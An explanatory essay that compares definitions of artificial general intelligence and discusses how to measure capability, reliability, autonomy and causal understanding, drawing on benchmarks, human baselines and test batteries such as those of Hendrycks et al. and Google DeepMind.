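# Which properties count as general intelligence: capability, reliability, autonomy and causal understanding

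## The four properties and why one score cannot show them all

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities at or above a stated human level. Definitions differ in the level they set and the properties they require, but capability, reliability, autonomy and causal understanding come up repeatedly. Judging whether a system is generally intelligent, or predicting when one will be, requires measuring these four properties separately, because developers usually publish the share of attempts that succeed, and very different systems can have the same share.

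Take two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, and give both the same ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same six and always fails the other four. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, every time, whatever happened on the last attempt. Run each of them through the ten tasks five times:

| Over five runs | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 60% | about 60% |
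| Tasks solved in all five runs | 6 | fewer than 1, on average |
| Tasks solved in at least one run | 6 | usually all 10 |

Which agent is better depends on whether someone checks its output. If someone can easily check each result and ask again after a failure, the erratic agent eventually completes all ten tasks, while the steady one completes only six. If nobody checks, the owner of the steady agent can give it those six tasks and give the other four to a person, but the owner of the erratic agent has no task that is safe to hand over. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and call the steady agent far more manageable. That seems right for unattended work, but the erratic agent may well be the better choice for work that somebody checks anyway.

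### What the four words mean

Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, when the task is clear, the tools work and somebody has set the system up well. It has breadth (how many kinds of task the system can do) and level (how well it does each). Benjamin Todd illustrates the difference with older systems in *Do we already have AGI?*, though he calls breadth "generality" and uses "capability" only for level. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was strong but narrow, while GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was perhaps general but weak. Of the two agents above, the erratic one has the broader capability because it can do every task in the set.

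A reliable system behaves consistently over many attempts, withstands small changes such as a reworded request, gives some signal when it is likely to fail, and keeps the harm from its failures small. Rabanser and colleagues took this account from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for consistent performance under the conditions a system was designed for.

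Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. No office would treat them as interchangeable, so the kind of failure matters as well as the success rate.

A system that never fails is consistent by definition, so a perfect success rate ensures reliability. Rabanser and colleagues extend this only to nearly perfect systems. *New Paper*, an essay for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, puts the success rate needed for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. Below that, they think, people still need to know what kind of failures to expect. A pocket calculator is the opposite of the erratic agent. It does its sums the same way every time and shows an error when someone divides by zero,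 but it can do very little else.

Autonomy is how far a system works without human direction, approval or correction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across company boundaries, describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and acts on its own, and an agent with low autonomy as one that pauses often for approval. Autonomy is awkward to measure because people partly decide how much of it a system has. A company can make a coding agent ask before every edit or let it work through the night, and the choice doesn't change how well the agent writes code. A more useful measure for judging the system is how much human help the work needs, which may be more or less than people give.

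A thermostat has a lot of autonomy but very little capability. A driverless taxi is autonomous and reliable, but its capability is narrow, since it can carry passengers across a city but cannot fill in a tax return. A more autonomous system also needs to be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when nobody reviews its output.

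Causal understanding is the ability to say what would happen if someone changed something, or what would have happened if things had gone differently, and not only what tends to occur together. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, so a program trained on years of readings could forecast storms well from the needle alone, every day and without help. But if someone opened the case and pushed the needle down by hand, a program that had learned only which things occur together would forecast a storm. Researchers call the push an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and overriding whatever normally sets it.

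To answer correctly, a system needs a causal model, which represents which variables influence which. Here air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, but the needle doesn't affect the weather. The same model can also answer questions about the past, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the barometer had been broken. Programs with and without this model can get identical scores on ordinary weather records, because those records include no cases where someone pushed the needle. A system can also have causal understanding and almost no other ability. For example, a small program that is useful only for one electrical circuit can use a correct diagram of that circuit to work out the effect of flipping any of its switches.

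### How a benchmark run produces a number

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, for example a question into an answer. Most of today's models learned to do this from data, without a programmer writing the rules. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. It gathers information, takes an action such as opening a web page or running code, observes the outcome, and repeats. The scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

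*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. It is better to leave that out when measuring autonomy, because otherwise every agent counts as autonomous before anyone has tested it.

In ReAct, a common scaffold design, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another design, the model first writes a complete plan without using any tools, then starts afresh and carries out the plan. Published scores don't separate what a model can do from what its scaffold lets it do, so Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared such designs on the same models and tasks.

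In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that this has an odd consequence, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. What counts as part of the system also affects whether AGI exists yet. Some people think existing models are intelligent enough for AGI and lack only the right scaffold. Todd doubts this, and adds that even if they are right, AGI won't exist until somebody builds that scaffold.

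A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them. GAIA, the one Starace used, has 466 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "trial" for each attempt at a task, "grader" for the logic that scores the trial, and "transcript" for the complete record of what the agent did.

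In each GAIA trial, the scaffold passes a question to the model, the agent searches and reads until it settles on an answer, and the grader records a 1 if the answer matches the key and a 0 if it doesn't. The success rate, or accuracy, is the average of these scores. Five trials on each of 165 tasks make 825 trials, so if 495 succeed, the success rate is 60%.

Testers repeat the trials because the outcomes vary, even when they turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the server can be enough to change a run. Many published benchmark figures still come from a single run, a practice Rabanser and colleagues criticize.

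The average does not show which tasks succeeded, so it cannot distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one. Much information is lost even before averaging, because a grader that checks only the final answer ignores how confident the agent was, whether a person helped, what damage a failure did, and whether a correct answer rested on causes or on a coincidence in the data. Reading the transcript can recover some of this, but the rest, especially the causal part, needs a different test. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic describes an attempt that failed the evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

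A success rate of 60% means little until one knows how people do on the same tasks. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people. Burnell and colleagues want those people to work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and tools. They propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Todd objects to comparisons with randomly selected people because employers hire specialists. The choice of group can determine whether a machine passes or fails, so a claim of "human level" is almost meaningless unless it names the group.

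In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that a machine will not necessarily be able to do what a person with a similar test score could do. For example, a person who passes the bar exam can usually also read a client's letter and notice that a page is missing. The exam doesn't test this ability because it was designed for people, so a machine could pass without having it.

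### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems did not have to be conscious or have any skill the job did not require. Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes its military context less clear.

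The term spread by another route. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he thought this too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard of it only some years afterwards. (Burnell and colleagues, with Legg among them, put the suggestion in 2001.)

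The book described systems with "autonomous self-control" that solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones, whereas Gubrud's definition focused on replacing human labour. Neither definition mentions reliability or causal understanding by name.

Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers who thought their field had become too narrow, as projects such as Deep Blue took up the attention. The term has always had critics, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Goertzel himself concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, but holds that some are more general than others, which is all that measurement requires.

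### What a forecast is about

Forecasters who give a date for AGI have some mix of the four properties in mind, and that mix determines which evidence is relevant to the forecast. Capability alone can transform a field where answers are easy to check. In mathematics, for example, a system that fails a hundred times before finding a proof is still useful, because software can reject the failed attempts. Replacing an employee takes more than capability, since few managers want to check every piece of an employee's work.

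Todd advises asking anyone who talks about AGI for their definition, and using narrower milestones where possible, such as those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its "Automated Coder" can do all the coding at a company building AGI, replacing the entire software engineering staff. This requires a lot of autonomy and reliability within one trade. Its "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which mainly requires breadth and a high level of capability. A forecaster could be right about when one milestone will be reached and wrong by years about the other.

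Judging a system starts with choosing a definition, because the definition settles which properties are necessary and at what level. If evaluators choose after seeing the scores, they can too easily pick the definition that gives the answer they hoped for. They then measure each property separately and check the results against real work. Burnell and colleagues say that their cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system in the workflow where people will use it. After that, evaluators can compare how fast the properties are improving and then reach a verdict. If the verdict is a forecast, its date depends on when the last required property reaches the necessary level.

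## Choosing which properties the definition requires

The same AI system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another on the same evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim under definitions that count task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or learning efficiency. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without data on machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and another judge might score some cases differently, but the definitions differ so much that some disagreement between them seems unavoidable.

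### Four influential definitions

A few years after Shane Legg suggested the term AGI, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote down a formula for intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from psychologists' definitions and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

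- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. The environment hands out the rewards, so it also sets the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
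- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth.

The definition needs weights because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's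 razor as a reason for the weights.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because it only plays chess. A crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. These comparisons rest on argument rather than calculation, because no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a practical test and acknowledged that this is not straightforward.

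Reliability affects an agent's score only through its average reward. If the ten tasks from the previous section were ten equally complex environments, the steady agent would earn a reward of 1 in six of them and 0 in the other four, the erratic agent would have an expected reward of 0.6 in each, and their scores would be equal. Causal understanding affects the score indirectly, because an agent's reward depends on the effects of its actions. An agent that knew only which things tend to occur together would lose reward in many environments.

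François Chollet, another AI researcher, objects to measuring performance at all. Developers can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

expected value of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

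Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a good solution the learner could not copy from its practice. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The full formula also weights each task by how much people care about it and averages over a chosen set of tasks. If two systems with priors of 0.1 both reach a skill of 1 on a task with difficulty 0.6, the one that needs 0.2 of experience scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, and the one that needs 0.5 scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.

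Chollet's formula penalizes inconsistent learning, where a system reaches the required skill after only some of its training runs. But it measures skill as an average over tests, so a system that performs erratically scores the same as a steady one with the same average. Chollet mentions that one could use the minimum instead of the average, which would make the definition a demanding test of reliability.

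Causal understanding is one way to score well under this definition. A program that has learned to predict the weather only from the barometer reading is short and fits the old weather records, but it fails in new situations, such as when somebody has pushed the needle down.

Chollet and Legg also disagree about whether people should be the standard. Legg and Hutter want one scale for every possible machine or animal. Chollet replies that human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore thinks that a measure of general intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, praises his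 definition but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI much less mathematically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition explicitly requires autonomy. It also implies reliability, because a worker who makes expensive mistakes does not outperform a careful one. The Charter doesn't mention learning or causes. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not repeat the definition.

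A definition by Google DeepMind researchers has two dimensions. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", grade systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and by generality (how wide a range of tasks they do at that level). They filled in the grid in September 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
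| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet |

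From "Competent" upwards, a machine is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate people. A general system qualifies for a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the closest level to what most people have meant by AGI.

The grid is based on six principles. A definition should concern capabilities, not processes, and include both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. It should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, and the definition should set out stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

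Morris and colleagues reached these principles by reviewing nine earlier proposals. One was by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2022 described AGI as flexible and general, "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs.

Side by side, the definitions require very different things:

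| Definition | Capability | Reliability | Autonomy | Causal understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Only through average reward | Not named | Only through its effect on reward |
| Chollet | New skills from little knowledge and practice | In learning, not in performance | Not named | Only where it helps in new situations |
| OpenAI's Charter | Better than people at most paid work | Implied | Required | Not named |
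| Morris and colleagues | Skilled-adult level on most cognitive tasks, for "Competent AGI" | Partly, as correctness and knowing one's limits | Left to whoever deploys the system | Abilities can count, an internal model cannot |
| Marcus | Flexible and general | Required, at human level or above | Not named | Not named |

### Judging what a system does, not how

The first of the six principles excludes requirements about how a system works, so the definition can't require a causal model. Morris and colleagues focus on what a machine can do because that is easier to measure and matters more for the machine's effects on the world. Scientists can't agree on how to detect thinking or consciousness in a machine. Language models also became powerful without learning the way people do, which suggests that a brain-like process isn't necessary. Morris and colleagues might change their position if researchers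 get better at understanding how models work internally.

An old philosophical objection is that intelligence can't be only a matter of output. In principle, a gigantic table could list a good answer to every question anyone might type. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that no one would call such a table intelligent. Legg and Hutter had already replied that they want a powerful machine, one that succeeds in a huge range of environments, and don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. If understanding affects performance in any environment, their measure includes it.

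For someone deciding whether to rely on a machine, Legg and Hutter have the stronger argument, as long as the table really covers everything. But no test covers everything, so testers have to guess from a few hundred tasks how the machine will do on the rest, and the mechanism matters a great deal for that guess. Maudlin compares this to looking at fruit in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough to tell that the fruit grew on a plant, but it would not be enough for a shopper who knew that many people were making convincing fakes. Developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, which strengthens Mitchell's warning against reading a machine's score like a person's.

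In a thread reported in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour, makes the related point that completely different processes can produce the same output, as with the two weather programs.

Causal ability is distinct from the causal model that may produce it. A system shows causal ability when it correctly says what would happen if someone pushed the needle. This is behaviour, so even a definition that strictly follows Morris and colleagues can require it. Requiring a causal model, such as an internal diagram in which air pressure drives the needle, is harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that definitions based on internals have been notoriously hard to apply, and that developers keep building systems that pass the behavioural substitutes without having the hoped-for internals. The definition should probably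 require causal ability but not a causal model, though any evidence about the model should still be used to predict how the system will behave outside the test.

### Treating autonomy as a choice about deployment

Morris and colleagues also leave autonomy out of the levels and give it a separate scale, which runs from a tool that people fully control to an agent that works alone. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow, as with the coding agent in the previous section. In Morris and colleagues' example, a learner taking a driving test will still have to steer, even if the car can drive itself anywhere.

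Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. An AI system might know enough to run large medical experiments on people, but society can refuse to let it. By that reasoning, the OpenAI Charter's definition describes the state of the world more than a machine. They call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs.

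This works well for permission but less well for ability. A company can permit an agent to work for a week, but permission doesn't enable the agent to remember on Thursday what it agreed to on Monday. Morris and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that the higher levels of autonomy may work well only if the system has certain metacognitive abilities, such as learning when to ask a person for help. A definition can therefore ignore how much freedom a system currently has and still require the ability to finish long tasks with little human help. That ability seems to be the part of "highly autonomous" worth keeping in a definition of intelligence.

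Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must also form new goals when it meets new situations and adapt as it pursues them. This would exclude any system that waits for a request, however well it performs. The requirement is coherent, but an employer who wants a tax return done has little reason to impose it, and it matters more to someone asking whether the machine is a new kind of independent actor.

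### Whether AGI is already here

In early 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI already exists. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They started from an ordinary definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted by Daily Nous.

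They then look for increasingly demanding evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation. The middle includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is making revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think the best language models have passed the lower two tiers, and that requiring the highest would be unfair because hardly any people reach it. On the lowest tier, other researchers at the university found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

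Much of the argument consists of removing requirements:

- **Reliability.** People have false memories and biases too, so a machine's false statements don't disqualify it.
- **Autonomy.** The Oracle of Delphi answered only when somebody asked, and a machine that did the same with accurate answers would still be intelligent.
- **Efficient learning.** A chess master who needed ten years is as good a player as one who got there in a single year.
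- **World models.** A system has one if it can answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances.

This leaves capability and the ability to answer causal questions. Given those requirements, the conclusion is reasonable. But Chollet would reject the chess example, because by his definition the player who learned in one year may well be more intelligent. He says that comparing the highest skill reached does not compare intelligence. Further tests of the models could not settle this disagreement over the definition.

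Todd, writing in the same period about much the same models, concluded that AGI had not arrived on the most prominent definitions. He agreed that the models were superhuman at some tasks, but found them worse than almost everyone at managing projects of more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Such lists go out of date within months, but Todd would still disagree with Chen and his co-authors if his were updated, because he compares the machine with specialists in each field and they compare it with an individual person, who is bad at most specialist work.

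Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote a reply to *Nature*. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Capraro adds that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalization and reliability. The early definitions of AGI don't name reliability, but a new one could require it.

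The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked experts what still separated AI systems from automating most cognitive labour, which is its working meaning of AGI. It mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to get there, so these are not the complaints of sceptics. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six barriers:

- work whose quality is hard to check, such as strategy or anything requiring taste
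- tasks that take people many hours, days or weeks
- messy environments with other people and unexpected obstacles
- reliability, including being confidently wrong
- adaptability, or learning on the job
- original insight

The post is undated and describes older systems. Original insight is probably the most outdated item on its list, because AI has since made new discoveries in mathematics. In one of the post's examples of a messy environment, a Claude model ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. The list also links reliability to long tasks, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. The list doesn't name causal understanding, but an agent that couldn't predict the effects of its actions would presumably struggle in a messy environment.

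Narayanan and Kapoor take neither side. They imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use tools. This version always finds the right page and can run any code it needs, so it plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. But it can't learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrain it. They think this system would arguably meet many definitions of AGI but still fail badly at many real tasks. They conclude that nobody should change their plans because a company announces AGI. That is fair if the announcement comes without a precise definition and test results, but it may go too far otherwise, since a business could learn quite a lot from them.

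### People are unreliable too

People fall short of both reliability and causal understanding, which is a problem for any definition that requires either one. They forget things, contradict themselves and blame the wrong cause when something breaks. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Marcus's criticism of earlier GPT models, argues that people also lack clean models of the world and rely on messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If general intelligence required a perfect causal model, no person would be generally intelligent.

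The fact that people also make mistakes rules out any definition that requires perfection, but not Marcus's, which requires reliability comparable to a person's. Whether a machine is that reliable has to be measured. A person who occasionally misremembers a date and a machine that occasionally invents a court case both make errors, but the rates and the consequences could be very different.

The kind of error also matters. In the same Daily Nous discussion, Elisa Freschi objects that language models make mistakes unlike human ones. Another commenter points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their own answers are shaky, and expects those warnings to match the professor's errors. AISI's experts had a similar worry about models that are confidently wrong. Colleagues can work around a person's gaps in knowledge if that person knows where they are. A fair comparison therefore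 requires giving people and machines the same tasks several times, asking both how confident they are, and recording the consequences each failure would have had.

A fair comparison of causal understanding would work the same way. People and the machine would answer the same questions about what an action would change, including questions about unfamiliar cases, and the machine would have to do as well as the people.

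### Writing the requirements down first

Most of these disputes come from choices that the parties never stated. Aguilera Briones observes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three of them open: which humans, which tasks and what conditions. Even the grid of Morris and colleagues has no list of tasks and no exact pass mark. They expect that a general system would have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks, but probably not all.

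Evaluators should write down the required properties, the human comparison group and the thresholds before testing begins. Suppose the steady and erratic agents must each solve at least nine tasks out of ten to pass. If succeeding once in five runs counts as solving a task, the erratic agent almost certainly passes and the steady agent fails. If an agent must succeed in all five runs, both fail. An evaluator who set the rule after testing could therefore report either result for the erratic agent from the same test data.

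A usable definition for a system meant to replace bookkeepers might require it to match the median bookkeeper with three years' experience on 90% of a fixed list of tasks. The system would have to do so in each of five runs, ask for human help no more often than the bookkeepers do, and predict the effect of a changed tax rule or a missing invoice as accurately as they can. The bookkeepers would get the same software and time. These figures are illustrative, and a hospital would want stricter ones.

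Aguilera Briones would add who chose the definition, who certifies the result, who may later revise the thresholds, and what each of them stands to gain. A company that profits from announcing AGI can still propose a good definition, but someone else should decide whether its system meets that definition.

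## Measuring capability across many abilities

Evaluators can't list and test every task that general intelligence covers, the way a firm could for bookkeeping, so they have to choose a sample. Psychologists have faced the same problem with people for more than a century, and some AI researchers now borrow their tests. Others combine models' existing scores on AI benchmarks.

### A test battery from human psychology

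Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, whose own definition required human-level reliability, is one of the co-authors. To decide which abilities to test, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which of them measure the same ability. The resulting battery has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points:

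| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
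| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain has narrower abilities that are scored separately. In general knowledge, common sense is worth 2 points, with no partial credit. A model must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a set about ordinary moral judgements, without searching the internet. Science is also worth 2 points, one for top marks in the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, and one for top marks in a second of these subjects.

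Such thresholds make the total score change in jumps. A model that improves from 84% to 86% on PIQA can gain 2 points, but a further improvement to 99% adds nothing. The thresholds also cap the score. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems cannot score higher in that subject.

Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they let evaluators use better tests as these appear. The battery therefore doesn't go out of date when one dataset does, but two careful evaluators could give the same model different totals.

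The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. This domain tests things people find easy, such as recalling the name of somebody they met yesterday or preparing a balance sheet in the new format their office agreed on earlier in the week. Developers can partly make up for the weakness by lengthening the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

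That objection is convincing only where the workaround fails. If a system keeps notes, finds the right one the next week and produces the correct balance sheet, it has done what the test requires, and a definition based on behaviour gives no grounds for rejecting the method. Behavioural evidence is more worrying. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and the first results suggested that they struggle to.

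In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model several generations behind the current ones. A newer model would probably score higher on reasoning. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which belongs to a series of abstract-reasoning tests that the battery counts under on-the-spot reasoning. Progress on avoiding invented facts has been slower. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got none of the 4 points for this, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Opus 5, a model from July 2026, a hallucination rate of 50% on a test of factual knowledge.

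In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine each missing point and judge that ordinary engineering can supply nearly all of them, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough. Khoja, who co-wrote the battery, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

It is not clear how many people would score 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% corresponds to someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree implies. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain. (Whether to average the domains or go by the weakest is a question for the final verdict.)

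### Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier batteries, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own framework, published in March 2026, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
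- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

Burnell and colleagues' list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the differences could change a system's result. Speed makes up a tenth of the earlier Hendrycks battery, whereas Burnell and colleagues want testers to report it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also treat social ability as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across common sense, image description and reasoning. Metacognition matters for reliability as well, because a system that can monitor its own thinking is more likely to warn people before it fails.

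In the first of three stages, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks, each aimed at one ability. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. They should be held out, meaning the developers have never seen them, and an independent organization should check the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. If it beats 640 out of 1,000 people on memory and 310 on attention, for example, its profile shows 64% for memory and 31% for attention.

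Burnell and colleagues think a system that scores below the human median on even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real work, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well at much of it. They also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which would match almost anyone in the human sample. They prefer this threshold to the best human score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The 99th percentile may still fall short of expert level, because a representative sample of a thousand adults contains very few tax lawyers or heart surgeons.

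The paper contains no test results, and its three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics on new ones. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet shown how well each faculty predicts performance in real work. The design supports claims of "human level" performance better than the earlier battery's does, but it is much more expensive because every new set of tasks needs a new sample of people.

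### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from scores on existing benchmarks. The scores come from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Different models have been tested on different benchmarks, so averaging the available scores would favor models tested on easier ones. A pupil who gets 90% on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 50% on a hard exam.

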